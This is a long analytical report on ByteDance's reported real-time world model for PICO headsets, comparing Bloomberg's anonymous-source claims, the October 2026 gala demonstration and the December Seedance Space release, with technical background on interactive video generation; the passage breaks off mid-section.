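# ByteDance's real-time spatial video model: the October 2026 target, what was released, and the rivals

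## World models, immersive video and ByteDance's part in both

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was preparing an AI model to generate interactive virtual worlds in real time for headsets from its Pico unit. Bloomberg's sources gave October as the earliest launch date, and one warned that plans might change, according to the version The Star published as *ByteDance joins AI elite in race to perfect world models* (2026). On 11 October a presenter demonstrated an unreleased ByteDance world model on stage, but the company did not release one that month. On 29 October the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 was still urging ByteDance to hurry up and release its world model, in *“世界”等待张一鸣* (2026). On 2 December the company released Seedance Space, which generates 180-degree stereoscopic video for a new headset, the PICO Space Pro, according to Lignel's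 *ByteDance Seedance Space generates 180-degree 3D video for PICO's new headset* (2026).

Interactive worlds and stereoscopic films are technically different, though people in the industry call both "spatial". Any comparison between what Bloomberg described and what ByteDance shipped depends on that difference.

### From a finished clip to a world that responds

A video model takes a request, such as a walk down a city street, and returns a finished clip. If the user would rather turn left at the corner, they have to write a new request and wait for another clip. A world model keeps generating frames and responds to the user's controls as it does so. When the user presses a key to turn left, the view gradually rotates until the side street appears, and the user can turn back partway through. The best-known models of this kind are Google DeepMind's Genie series. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and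 Qi, 2026) introduced the latest version.

A clip model cannot simply accept key presses, because it generates all the frames of a clip at once. *StableWorld* (2026) calls this usual arrangement full-sequence generation. Most video models are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it over many steps until a picture remains. Each frame depends on the later ones as well as the earlier ones, so no frame is final until they all are. A user cannot turn left at second three, because the model has been working on second ten from the start. The process is also slow. *Vidu S2* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual wait at minutes or even tens of minutes. Standard models cannot keep up with a user because each clip takes dozens of denoising steps, according to *Solaris* (2026), a paper on a model that generates software interfaces as live video.

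Turning such a model into a world model takes two changes, according to the survey by Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*. The model has to generate each frame from earlier frames only, and it has to take the user's action as an input. They write the result as

$$o_{t+1} \sim p_\phi(o_{t+1} \mid H_t, a_t, c_t)$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the next image and $a_t$ is the user's latest action. $H_t$ is the history, which contains every image so far and the earlier actions and instructions. $c_t$ is any further instruction, such as a line of text or a reference picture. The model $p_\phi$ assigns probabilities to possible next images, and the system samples one, shows it, adds it to the history and repeats the process. In the street example, $a_t$ is the key for "left" and $H_t$ is the record of the walk up to the corner. A clip model gets one instruction at the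 beginning and has no $a_t$.

The term "world model" has looser uses too. World Labs, AI researcher Fei-Fei Li's company, calls it one of the most overloaded terms in AI. Its *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts systems called world models by their output. Renderers produce pictures for people to look at, simulators produce the geometry and physical state of a scene, and planners produce actions for a robot or other agent. Under this scheme, a model that turns a sentence into a drone shot is a renderer, and so is Google's interactive Genie 3. A company could therefore call a clip generator a world model without departing from how others use the term. Tan Dai, president of ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, has come close to doing so. *OpenAI、Google、腾讯已兵临城下，世界模型* (李, 2026) reports his view that there are many schools of world model and that video generation is a very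 effective one.

Only the narrow sense of "world model" is useful for judging ByteDance's October target. In that sense, a world model generates an environment and keeps updating it in response to a user's actions. Seedance, ByteDance's family of video models, has not met that definition. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a test of interactive world models, lists Seedance 2.0 with OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1 as passive generators, which give the user no real-time control.

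### Frame rate, latency and consistency

Frame rate is the number of new images per second (fps). Latency is the delay between a user's action and the image that reflects it. The two are easy to confuse in ByteDance's case because Bloomberg's source gave 20 fps and a latency of about 0.05 seconds, which is also the gap between images at 20 fps. But a system can deliver a smooth 24 fps with half a second of latency, so the view keeps moving for half a second after the user releases a key.

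Real-time generation means producing each frame as fast as the screen shows it, so that the next frame can depend on what the user just did. Speed alone does not guarantee this, because many systems generate a short segment of several frames at a time, and a new instruction has to wait for the next segment. Vidu S2, by Zhang and colleagues, streams digital characters that a user can talk to and direct. They chose finer-grained segments for its training captions, partly to make it react faster.

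Consistency is how well a generated world keeps its layout and objects when the user looks away and returns. Suppose a user sees a red door on the right side of a street, turns left, walks a few steps and turns back. A model of the Genie type has no stored map that records the door's color, so it has to rely on the earlier frames when it generates the new one. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, give the example of trees beside a building that stay the same as they pass in and out of view. They explain that this is harder than making an ordinary clip because the model bases each frame on frames it generated itself, so small inaccuracies accumulate.

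A model can keep a door in place and still fail to keep track of things that move. Liu and colleagues point out that many models update only what is in view, so a cyclist who leaves the picture may not have moved down the road when the user looks back. Objects that the user handles add another difficulty, which 梦瑶 (2026) explains with the example of a cup in *AI从「造图」卷到「造世界」，这次真有点科幻了*. Keeping a cup's appearance steady through a video is now relatively easy, but if somebody pushes it off the table, the model has to track where the cup is, what it touches and what happens when it lands.

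### Depth and movement in a headset

Each eye sees the world from a slightly different position, and the brain uses the differences between the two views to perceive depth. A headset recreates this stereoscopic depth by showing each eye a separate image. A generative model therefore has to produce twice as many pixels and also make the two images agree about where everything is. Mandal, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *EPIC* that current video models target ordinary screens, and that flicker or mismatches between the two views can be tolerable on a screen but highly disruptive in a headset.

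Headsets also differ in which movements they track. IEEE's *The Differences between 3DoF and 6DoF, and Why* separates rotation from translation, with three degrees of freedom (DoF) in each. Turning the head left or right, nodding, and tilting it toward a shoulder are rotations. Moving forward, sideways or up is translation. A headset with three degrees of freedom tracks only the direction the wearer is looking, and one with six also tracks the wearer's position. Meta tells its headset owners that they have six if they can get closer to an object.

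A film shot from a fixed camera offers only three degrees of freedom, even in a headset that tracks all six. "Turning left in the street" can therefore mean two things. A viewer of such a film can look left at the corner and see a part of the picture that was already there, but walking into the side street requires images that don't exist yet, or a stored scene from which to render them. So a view that smoothly follows the head is not evidence that a model is generating anything live.

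### Three things called "spatial"

Bloomberg described the reported model as "real-time spatial video generation". Its sources meant an interactive generated world that responds to a headset user's voice or movements. Such a world does not need a three-dimensional model of the place. World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) presents a system that generates video as the user explores, with no explicit 3D representation, on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip.

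A 180-degree stereoscopic film is video covering the half-sphere in front of the viewer, with a separate image for each eye. The format, also known as VR180, is older than generative video. *A Camera-Native Stereo VR180 Dataset* (2026) deals with footage from cameras with hemispherical lenses, and mentions 396,597 captioned web clips that other researchers collected to train stereoscopic video generators. Seedance Space generates such films from a prompt instead of recording them with a camera. In the launch text that 雷峰网 published as *PICO Space Pro 正式发布，分体式架构赋能全新空间智能体验*, PICO describes a separate picture for each eye and a viewer who turns to look around.

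A reconstructed 3D scene consists of geometry. One common method, Gaussian splatting, represents a place as many soft-edged coloured blobs, or splats, each with a position in space, and the headset draws them from the wearer's position. The scene stays consistent almost automatically because the red door is part of the data. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that these methods need an explicit 3D representation, whereas Genie 3 creates its worlds frame by frame. The scene doesn't have to copy a real place. World Labs' Marble generates splats from text or pictures, along with solid surfaces that a physics engine can use.

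PICO's December launch featured splats as well as Seedance Space. 雷峰网 lists time-varying splats that let a wearer walk into a recorded concert, and an interactive splat version of the Old Summer Palace in Beijing. A wearer's freedom to walk around at the launch is therefore not evidence of what Seedance Space can do.

| What the user does | Interactive generated world | 180-degree stereoscopic film | Reconstructed 3D scene |
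|---|---|---|---|
| Looks left | The model generates the new view | The headset shows another part of the same picture, up to its edge | The headset draws the stored scene from a new angle |
| Steps forward | The model generates the new view | The viewpoint stays put | The headset draws the scene from the new position, as far as the geometry extends |
| Asks for rain | Rain, if the model accepts such instructions | No change | No change, unless a developer has prepared it |
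| Looks back at the red door | Red, if the model is consistent | Red, if the film still shows it | Red |

The film has one large economic advantage because a company generates it once and shows it to everyone. Zhang and colleagues compare the amounts that must be generated. If each of $N$ users wants an amount $\alpha$ of live content, the total is proportional to $\alpha N$. If each wants an amount $\beta$ of ready-made content and each clip gets $m$ views, the total is only $\beta N/m$. They conclude that demand for live generation will be much greater, but this follows only if people want about as much live content as ready-made content, which they assume without offering evidence. The same formula also shows the burden on the provider, which must generate a hundred times as much for a live service if demand is equal and each ready-made clip gets a hundred views.

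A system can combine these types. Zhang and colleagues convert their live characters into left-eye and right-eye streams for a headset and call the result "spatial video". The video is both stereoscopic and real-time, but they present the work as a feasibility study, and the user meets a character instead of exploring a place. Vidu S2 comes from Tsinghua University and Shengshu Technology, which 李 lists among ByteDance's investments.

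### ByteDance, Seed, Seedance and Pico

Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded ByteDance in 2012. The Beijing company runs TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, and The Information lists Liang as chief executive. Zhang gave up that post in 2021, with a letter that named virtual reality among the technologies already emerging, according to 字母榜. Bloomberg says Zhang now personally oversees development of the reported model.

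Seed is ByteDance's AI research team, and Seedance is its family of video generation models. Version 2.5, the basis of Seedance Space, came out at the end of July 2026. It raised the maximum length of a single clip from 15 to 30 seconds and accepts up to 50 reference items at once, according to 李. Seedance also supplies video generation to CapCut, ByteDance's editing app, and to its chatbot Doubao. Seed also works on geometry. Depth Anything 3 recovers 3D structure from images, and Seed3D 2.0, from April 2026, generates 3D objects.

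Seed's work on world models proper is more recent. 字母榜 dates it to 2024, when Zhou Chang joined from Alibaba to lead the research. ByteDance judged at the time that neither the technical route nor the business was clear enough, so it put video models first. After the Spring Festival of 2026, Seed added a group led by Fan Haoqi, a former Meta researcher, to work on 3D simulation for entertainment and games. Separate work focuses on robots.

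ByteDance bought the headset maker PICO in 2021. 字母榜 cites a report by the magazine Caixin that Zhang travelled to the city of Weifang to negotiate the deal himself. ByteDance engineers had already worked on a confidential project for augmented-reality glasses in 2020, according to Osawa in *ByteDance’s VR Unit Stumbles in Early Effort to Challenge Meta*. PICO said in December 2026 that it had had two million users over ten years, far fewer than ByteDance's video apps.

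## What was reported about the model before October

Bloomberg published its story on 7 September 2026. Everything it revealed about the model came from people familiar with the project who asked not to be named. *ByteDance is preparing a real-time spatial video model under Zhang Yiming* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the story the same day on the technology site The Next Web, which had not verified the account. A ByteDance spokesperson did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, and the company had neither confirmed nor denied the story.

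According to those people, ByteDance was building the model on Seedance. Users would create worlds for livestreams, games and short dramas (serials in very short episodes for phones), and a Pico wearer would steer them by voice or movement. 箫雨 (2026), in *字节跳动新AI模型曝光*, a Chinese summary of the story, adds that the model could also serve spatial computing environments and interfaces. The summary also describes ByteDance as competing with Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in robotics and autonomous systems, although the uses the sources listed are mostly entertainment.

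The speed figures are less well sourced than the rest of the story. 箫雨 attributes both, 20 fps and a latency of about 0.05 seconds, to a single insider. Images at 20 fps are 0.05 seconds apart, so the two figures may be the same measurement expressed in two ways. If the insider meant the time needed to generate each image, a wearer would notice a longer delay, because the movement data has to reach a data centre and the picture has to come back. If the 0.05 seconds covers the whole trip, the claim is much more ambitious. Neither figure measures the resolution or how long a world keeps its layout.

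Generating the worlds in the cloud was meant to make headsets cheaper. The headset would send the wearer's words and movements to a data centre, which would do the heavy computation and stream back the images. The headset could then use a weaker processor, because it would only have to track its wearer and display the stream. 字母榜 points out that this moves the cost of the computation to the data centre rather than removing it.

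The headset PICO was then preparing to launch does not fit this plan very well. IT之家's *原定 9 月 2 日发布，字节 PICO Space Pro 头显发布时间调整至今年第四季度* (2026) reported that its expected main processor had twice the CPU and GPU performance of the Qualcomm chip in the previous model, the Pico 4 Ultra. PICO eventually set a list price of 15,999 yuan, more than three times that of the previous generation, according to 钛媒体's *15999的新PICO，装得下字节的新“世界”吗？*. Any saving would have to come in later devices, which is how TechNode (2026) described it.

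Bloomberg's sources said Zhang Yiming had been coordinating different business units and assigning AI resources and computing power to the project. The plan needs someone with that authority because it combines a model from Seed, computing from Volcano Engine, ByteDance's content apps and a headset from PICO. Zhang is no longer chief executive, so his involvement, if the sources were right, suggests that the project was important to the company.

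### How firm the October date was

Bloomberg's sources said that the model could launch "as soon as" the following month, but one of them warned that the plan could change and said the timing was not settled. TechNode likewise reported in a brief the next day that the model could launch as early as October but that ByteDance had not finalised the timing.

Taken literally, this gives an earliest date but no latest one, so it would have been consistent with a December release or a decision to drop the project. It does show that in early September somebody close to the work thought October was realistic, which suggests that ByteDance already had a working system of some kind. But nobody at ByteDance had publicly committed to the month, so "target" is a slightly strong word for it.

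### The June leak

In June 2026, three months earlier, the Chinese business news site 36Kr had reported a firmer deadline. Wu Yonghui, who leads Seed, had told the team to release at least one world model by the end of the year and benchmark it against Google's Genie 3. The report by Zhou Xinyu, which 36Kr's English-language sister site KrASIA adapted as Cheng (2026), *ByteDance sets four AI priorities for 2026*, listed world models first among the four priorities.

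Unlike the October date, this goal can be missed, because it has a deadline of 31 December 2026 and a named rival for comparison. But it was an internal goal that a manager had set for a team, and 36Kr learned of it from unnamed people. The comparison was also likely to become outdated, since Google was working on a successor, Genie 4, which it released on 28 October.

The Information, a US technology publication, reported in 2025 that Seed was already developing a world model under Zhou Chang, citing four people with knowledge of the matter. 36Kr later also reported that Zhou led the work, and described the organisation around him.

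By that account, ByteDance formed a small research group in 2025 to work on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which combine visual perception, language understanding and action planning, and are used mainly in robots. Li Hang, the head of ByteDance AI Lab, and Wang Wenqian, a Seed researcher, led the work. Li focused on simulation data and Wang on natural data. Seed merged their groups under Zhou after the Lunar New Year of 2026. Fan Haoqi's new 3D simulation group also reported to Zhou.

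So by the spring ByteDance had at least two lines of research that it called world models, one for robots and one for entertainment. Bloomberg's description is closer to the second but does not obviously match it, because Fan's group worked on 3D simulation, while Bloomberg's sources described a video model built on Seedance.

Cheng mentions another possible origin, under a different priority. In 2026 the Seedance team was working on what it called dynamic generation, in which a user's instructions change a video's content and plot in real time. That sounds much like a Seedance-based model for livestreams and short dramas. Bloomberg may have described this work, Fan's, or a project that combined them under Zhang's coordination, but it is unclear from the published accounts which. The difference matters because ByteDance could release an interactive version of Seedance without finishing the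 world model that Wu asked for, or the other way round.

### The budget and the internal test

36Kr's sources said that world models had the largest data budget of any of ByteDance's model directions, ahead of text, coding and video. For 2026 it had reached eight figures in yuan, or between about $1.5 million and $14.7 million at the exchange rate Cheng uses, 6.79 yuan to the dollar. The money was for VLA, long video and 3D training data. The budget did not include the computing power that Bloomberg's sources said Zhang was assigning.

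Data spending is a reasonable indicator of ByteDance's priorities. 36Kr attributes the results of Seedance 2.0 partly to a large pool of training data and a review team of more than 2,000 people. One data supplier said ByteDance was spending three to four times as much on world model data as other companies. That ratio is best treated as an impression of the market, because a supplier knows what its own customers pay it but may know much less about the data they buy elsewhere or collect themselves.

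The results had not kept up with the spending. A person close to Seed said Wu had repeatedly told internal meetings that the work on world models and robots had fallen short of expectations. Another member of Seed said internal tests in early 2026 had placed ByteDance's world model about 10% behind the best in the world.

The 10% figure is hard to interpret because Cheng names no test, scale or competitor. On a test scored out of 100, it could mean a score of 72 against a rival's 80, but there is no standard scale for comparing world models. A model could also trail only slightly in picture quality but react too slowly to be usable, and an average score could hide this.

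The figure was also at least several months old by September. Fan's group began only after the Lunar New Year, so tests in early 2026 probably measured the work of the earlier groups, which had concentrated on robots. The figure supports the claim that ByteDance was behind at the start of the year, but it is poor evidence about the model that Bloomberg's sources expected in October.

### The headset's postponement

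PICO had planned to launch the Space Pro on 2 September. On 24 August, it cancelled the Beijing event and moved the launch to the fourth quarter, as Reeves (2026) reported for the virtual-reality site VR.org. PICO wrote in its notice that the hardware and software had already "reached a high level of completion", but that during the final checks of the user experience it had seen "an exciting new opportunity" (in translation) that it wanted to include in the first release. 李 adds that PICO intended to use the extra time for a major upgrade of the software experience.

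Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a model for Pico headsets might arrive in October, the first month of the fourth quarter. The model may have been the exciting opportunity, since the dates fit and a company has good reason to launch a new headset together with a model that needs one.

PICO did not say so, though, and its notice, as IT之家, Reeves and 李 relayed it, does not mention a video model. The strongest published case for a connection came after the launch, when 钛媒体 argued that PICO had used the three months to bring its hardware into line with ByteDance's AI plans, including world models. That is the writer's interpretation, and the article repeats PICO's official explanation without citing a source for anything more specific. It also names two products of the delay, Seedance Space and the Doubao assistant built into the headset's operating system. The assistant would count as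 a major software upgrade even if ByteDance had no world model. The connection between the postponement and the reported model is therefore a plausible inference.

### Repetition and a partial denial

On 8 September a second outlet, the Chinese financial paper STAR Market Daily, appeared to confirm Bloomberg's story. 徐赐豪 (2026) wrote in *字节跳动将推出实时空间视频生成AI模型* that the paper's own reporter had learned of the model. The short item compares the model to Google's Genie and describes users inside a highly immersive three-dimensional environment.

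This item is weak confirmation. It came out the morning after 箫雨's summary of Bloomberg and describes the model in almost the same Chinese words. Both call Seedance ByteDance's existing "cinema-grade" video model, and both list livestreams, short dramas and games in that order. The simpler explanation is that the item draws on Bloomberg without crediting it, though the reporter may have checked the story with someone at ByteDance and then borrowed the wording. The item also leaves out the date, the speed figures and Zhang's role, so even a separate source would support only the model's existence, its basis in Seedance and its uses.

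The next day 李 reported in National Business Daily that ByteDance had still not responded officially, and that a person with knowledge of the matter had called some of the market rumours untrue, without saying which. The person could have meant the October date, the frame rate, Zhang's involvement or a rumour that Bloomberg never printed. Someone who wanted to deny the whole project could have done so just as easily, which is perhaps slight evidence that it exists. But this source was also anonymous and gave even less detail than Bloomberg's, and the statement does not refute any particular claim.

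Later articles made the original claims look firmer than they were. On 29 October 字母榜 gave about 20 fps as the current performance of ByteDance's world model, which it called free of stutter but not smooth. The figure came from one insider and described one model, but the article applied it to all of ByteDance's work on world models and cited no new measurement. It also described the project from the June leak as based on Seedance and designed for Pico headsets. Those details are absent from Cheng's version of the leak but match Bloomberg's September story. In December 钛媒体 was more careful and credited the same figure to media reports.

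### What the anonymous reports can establish

Most articles published after 7 September are based on Bloomberg's report, so the number of articles is a misleading measure of the evidence. Comparing Bloomberg, The Information and 36Kr is more useful because each cited its own sources. Those sources could overlap, since all three outlets spoke to people around the same company and none named them. But The Information and 36Kr published before Bloomberg, so they cannot have copied from it.

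| Claim | Where it first appeared | Other reporting |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance is developing a world model | The Information, 2025, from four people | 36Kr and Bloomberg, from their own sources |
| Zhou Chang leads the research | The Information, 2025 | 36Kr, from its own sources |
| The model is built on Seedance | Bloomberg | 36Kr on the Seedance team's real-time work, which may be a different project; STAR Market Daily, possibly from Bloomberg |
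| It generates worlds in the cloud for Pico headsets | Bloomberg | Repetition |
| It runs at 20 fps with about 0.05 seconds of latency | Bloomberg, from one person | Repetition |
| Zhang oversees it and assigns computing power | Bloomberg | Repetition |
| It could launch in October at the earliest | Bloomberg | Repetition |
| Seed must release a world model by the end of 2026 | 36Kr | Repetition |
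| ByteDance's world model was about 10% behind the best | 36Kr, from one person | Repetition |

Anonymous insiders are good sources on whether a project exists and who runs it, because many people in a company know these things and reporters can ask several of them. Before October, three outlets had reported over about a year that ByteDance was working on a world model, so its existence was well supported. Zhou's role has similar support from two of those outlets.

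A performance figure is different because the person who passes it on may not know whether it came from a normal session or the best run in a laboratory, and readers cannot check. PICO also had an expensive headset to sell in the fourth quarter, and a story about a fast model for Pico users could help sell it. 36Kr's unflattering details are a little easier to believe, since ByteDance had nothing obvious to gain from telling people that its model was behind and that the head of Seed was unhappy, though individual employees can have grievances or rivalries of their own.

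Reports about plans are even harder to check, because a company can change its plans after a source describes them accurately, as Bloomberg's source warned. A missed October release would therefore not show that the sources had invented the date. Presenting the model on stage that month would not be enough to confirm the specifications they gave, and the speed figures in particular needed a measurement from someone who had used the model.

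## The stage demonstration of 11 October

ByteDance showed a world model at a televised gala on 11 October. Its subsidiary Douyin Group, which runs the Douyin app, co-produced the gala with Beijing Satellite TV under the title 2026美好奇妙夜 (roughly "2026 Night of Beauty and Wonder"), according to 慢放's *2026美好奇妙夜*. It was the eighth since 2018 and featured more than 60 acts. Earlier editions had Douyin's name in the title, and 慢放 takes its removal as a sign that the gala now promotes a whole range of ByteDance products. Technology was a theme in its own right for the first time, according to DoNews' *奇妙撑场，美好扩容，2026美好奇妙夜藏着什么新故事？*.

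The presenter was Tim, of the Chinese video channel 影视飓风 (MediaStorm). He worked with a keyboard and mouse, and the audience watched a screen.

### The demonstration step by step

Accurate control and consistency over time matter in a world that a user can direct, according to 机器之心's *给世界模型装上“生成式显卡”！Code World Model 2.0实现30分钟一镜到底* (2026). Tim's demonstration appeared to show both.

He began by typing one sentence, which produced what 梦瑶 described the next day as a room seen from the height of a tiny person. This was the least informative step, because ordinary video models also turn a sentence into a convincing room. Tim chose the scale, and 慢放 says he made the person small and the objects large to bring out the model's physics and real-time interaction. Contact with an object is indeed easier to see when the object is large. The scale also makes the model's task easier, because a single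 room can serve as the whole world and there is less to keep consistent in a room than in a street.

Tim then flew through the room on a paper plane, steering with the keyboard and mouse. This response to live input would distinguish a world model from a clip generator. The flight also needs stable geometry, so that a table seen from above is still the same table when the plane passes beneath it.

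The footage is consistent with all of this, but an audience can't tell a finished clip of a flight from a flight that somebody is steering. A demonstration can address this. In November, Ant Group, Westlake University and Zhejiang University presented Code World Model 2.0, a system that generates video from a simple program-controlled scene. Their racing demonstration showed a real game controller in the corner of the picture, 机器之心 reports, so viewers could see the stick move and the car turn together. They also showed half an hour of driving without a cut or reset. The published descriptions of Tim's flight include nothing comparable, nor any account of whether he flew away from an object and came back to find it unchanged.

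Next, Tim asked for a spoon. One appeared in the room, and his character climbed it. A model would need to support editing during play to do this, adding the spoon at the right size without disturbing the rest of the room. It would also have to track the spoon's surface so that the character could climb without sinking into it. 梦瑶 treats the scene as evidence that the model can track the state of its world and predict the effects of actions. The clips show a character on a spoon, but they are poor evidence about the editing, because a cut could hide a long wait between the request and the spoon's appearance, and viewers cannot tell what else Tim could have asked for.

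He also drew a door that joined the room to outer space. The Chinese accounts call it a 任意门, after the door in the *Doraemon* comics that opens onto any place. The model may have kept the room in existence while generating space on the other side, which would be difficult because it would have to maintain both places and the connection between them. Or it may have simply replaced one scene with the other when the character crossed the threshold, which would be trivial. A return trip through the door would help show which it did, especially if the spoon were still standing where Tim had left it, but none of the accounts describes one.

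The last step was more practical. Tim previewed a famous scene from the Hong Kong film *King of Comedy* in a virtual set by drawing a path for the camera. DoNews says the scene once required more than ten camera positions. The set and the actors have to keep their shape from every point on the path, so this again requires stable geometry. It doesn't require real-time generation, because the model receives the entire path before it starts. ByteDance already sold a similar feature in Seedance 2.5, which, according to 字母榜, lets users mock up poses, movements and camera moves with untextured 3D models and generates a video from the mock-up.

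Tim's presentation also covered uses outside entertainment. DoNews and 慢放 both list, in the same order, rehearsals for fire rescue, rare traffic situations for driverless cars and practice environments for robots. Both articles also cite the same figure for the daily use of ByteDance's Doubao models. The two writers may have watched the same show or worked from the same publicity material, so their agreement is weak evidence of the model's potential.

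### What kind of system it may have been

Even a fully live demonstration would not show how the system worked. It could have generated the view frame by frame, as Genie does, or built a 3D scene from Tim's sentence and rendered it with something like a game engine. With a stored 3D scene, the stable furniture and the flight would be nearly automatic, and the impressive part would be how quickly the system made the room and the spoon. For this approach, ByteDance could have drawn on Fan Haoqi's simulation group and its Seed3D models, which produce objects that users can load into a physics simulator.

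Code World Model 2.0 uses a mixed design, in which ordinary code tracks the objects, the rules of motion and the camera, and a video model uses this information to generate realistic images. According to 机器之心, this division makes precise control easier because one model no longer has to both simulate the physics and render the images.

The descriptions of the October demonstration weakly suggest that the system uses explicit geometry. 慢放 mentions a "physics engine" and a three-dimensional scene that a user can enter and change in real time, and 梦瑶 mentions 3D scene reconstruction. But writers often use such terms loosely for anything that looks three-dimensional, and ByteDance did not publish its own description.

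### Live or recorded

The accounts differ on whether Tim operated the model live. DoNews says that he typed the sentence at the gala, and 梦瑶 also presents it as a live demonstration. On 29 October, however, 字母榜 wrote that Tim had shown "a video", which may be loose wording or may mean that he played a recording.

The publicity for the broadcast gives little indication of whether the show was live or recorded. 时间视频's *2026美好奇妙夜阵容官宣，10月11日北京卫视播出* (2026) gave the broadcast time as 19:30 on 11 October. A 时间视频 post from 10 October shows the singer 张韶涵 (Angela Chang) rehearsing in Beijing, and 北京新闻's *今晚19:30，相约2026抖音美好奇妙夜！精彩已就位* (2026) announced minutes before the start that the stage was lit. These details are consistent with a live show, but none of the three posts calls it live, and a broadcaster could promote a recorded gala in much the same way.

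Knowing whether the gala was live would not settle whether the model was running live, because a live show can play a recorded clip and a recorded show can film a model as it runs.

Another act that evening shows how hard it is for an audience to tell whether visuals are responding to a performer. The dancer 杨丽萍 (Yang Liping) performed her peacock dance in front of a digital peacock that moved in time with her. 慢放 explains that the production team filmed the dancers' hand movements beforehand, gave the recording to Seedance 2.5 as a reference, and played the resulting video on the big screen, so the peacock was not responding to her. DoNews makes it sound interactive by describing the bird as dancing along with her movements. In another act, the singer 胡彦斌 (Hu Yanbin) used software that turned hand gestures into layers of music, so at least one system on the stage did respond to a performer.

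Tim may have also demonstrated the model outside the gala. 棠宁 (2026), in *张一鸣的世界模型，藏不住了*, reports that a blogger called 橘AI visited 影视飓风 and watched Tim demonstrate ByteDance's latest world model. The blogger's note on the social network Xiaohongshu lists much of what the gala audience saw, including the door and an old film with a freely controlled camera, and also mentions doctors training in virtual-reality glasses. If Tim could run the model at his own company, it was probably a working system and not an effect prepared for one evening. But 棠宁 does not report that the blogger took the controls, and gives no date for the visit. ByteDance had not confirmed the details.

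### What a broadcast cannot measure

The October demonstration could not confirm either of the speed figures from Bloomberg's source, a frame rate of 20 fps and a latency of 0.05 seconds. Chinese television always shows 25 or 50 images a second, so a broadcast can make 20 fps video look like any other. The latency is even harder to check, because 0.05 seconds is little more than one image at 25 images a second. A viewer could not measure it reliably from a recording, even if Tim's hand and the screen were in the same shot. A half-second delay would be visible in such a shot, but a producer could hide it by cutting to the screen just after each key press.

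The model's resolution can't be inferred from the sharpness of the picture. Volcano Engine supplied the gala with AI upscaling for a screen 20 metres across, which 慢放 says could turn 720p or 1080p material into 8K or even 16K. 慢放 doesn't say whether Tim's segment was upscaled. If it was, the audience saw some detail that the world model didn't generate.

None of the accounts gives the length of a session either. Small errors accumulate over a long run, so one run in which Tim made the room, flew around it, climbed the spoon and left through the door would be far harder than five short runs that each started from a fresh scene. The clips accompanying 梦瑶's article are too short to show which happened.

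There is also no record of failures. Tim may have succeeded with the first sentence he typed, or he and ByteDance may have tried fifty and kept the best. Such selection is normal in a stage show and needn't involve deception, but it means the demonstration can show roughly what the model does when it works well, not how often it works well.

Outsiders did not get to use ByteDance's model. 梦瑶 had tried six or seven world-model products that year, but wrote about this one from its showing at the gala. When Google released Genie 4 later that month, some people declared game engines dead, but 机器之心 found that the model fell somewhat short of expectations in actual use. That suggests some caution in judging ByteDance's model from a demonstration.

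### Whether it was the reported model

The gala fell in the month that Bloomberg's sources had named, so it is easy to assume a connection. 棠宁 makes it explicitly, writing that October had arrived and the demonstration had come before the launch event.

The reported model and the one Tim demonstrated are both described as producing interactive worlds for entertainment that a user creates with words. The reported model was meant for PICO headsets, whereas Tim used a keyboard and mouse. The two could still be connected, since a theatre audience can't all see through one headset. But a flat picture on a screen gives no evidence that the model could produce a matching image for each eye or keep up with a moving head.

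Either Seed's 3D simulation group or the Seedance team could have made the system shown on stage. ByteDance did not name the model, and it is unclear from the accounts of the gala whether it was based on Seedance.

棠宁's article also shows how easily people could take the demonstration as support for the older claims. 棠宁 interprets the ambiguous 0.05 seconds as end-to-end latency and concludes that ByteDance's cloud rendering and streaming had reached a usable standard, but the gala provided no measurement to support this. Some of the online reactions 棠宁 quotes were more sceptical. One person said the system was just a video generation model under a different name, while another called it "the real metaverse". The footage can't settle that disagreement, but letting a sceptic control the system with the keyboard probably would.

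ByteDance most likely had a working prototype of an interactive world model by October. The anonymous reports had already made that plausible, several writers describe the same set of functions, and a blogger apparently saw a similar demonstration elsewhere. It is plausible, but less certain, that the prototype was the reported model or shared parts with it. The demonstration adds almost nothing to what was known about the model's speed.

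### No release by 1 December

The day after the gala, 梦瑶 wrote that the model had not yet been formally released and called the demonstration its first appearance. DoNews on 16 October and 慢放 on 19 October described the model as still in development. According to 字母榜, ByteDance had still not officially published any details of it by 29 October. None of these articles gives a release date, a waiting list or a way for outside developers to apply for access.

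The evidence for November is thinner and consists mainly of a lack of reports. ByteDance is not known to have announced a release or a public test between 12 October and 1 December. Chinese technology sites were following world models closely in those weeks and would probably have reported a public test of a model that had already appeared on national television. A private trial with selected creators is harder to rule out, because Tim evidently had some kind of access before the gala, and ByteDance could have extended it to others without announcing it.

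## What generating a world in real time for a headset requires

Published research makes the frame rate given by Bloomberg's source easy to believe, since several groups have described video models that run at 20 fps or more on a single data-centre chip. The source's other speed figure, a delay of 0.05 seconds between a wearer's movement and the new picture, is hard to believe because it is much shorter than those groups' published systems achieve, including ByteDance's, which takes about 0.16 seconds.

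### Making a video model fast

*Helios* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wan2.1, Alibaba's open clip model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), needs roughly 50 minutes on one Nvidia A100 chip to make five seconds of acceptable video. That is about 600 times too slow for live use. At each denoising step, the model compares every part of every frame with every other part, so doubling a clip's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

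*Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at ByteDance Seed removed most of this work. They changed a clip model to generate frames in order. The model saves its intermediate results for earlier frames in a KV cache, so it doesn't have to process the whole walk down the street again each time the user takes a step.

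The cache would grow throughout a session and slow the model down, so Lin and colleagues limited it to 30 compressed frames, or five seconds of video, plus the first frame. Each compressed frame represents four ordinary ones, so the model produces four frames at a time, which limits how quickly it can react.

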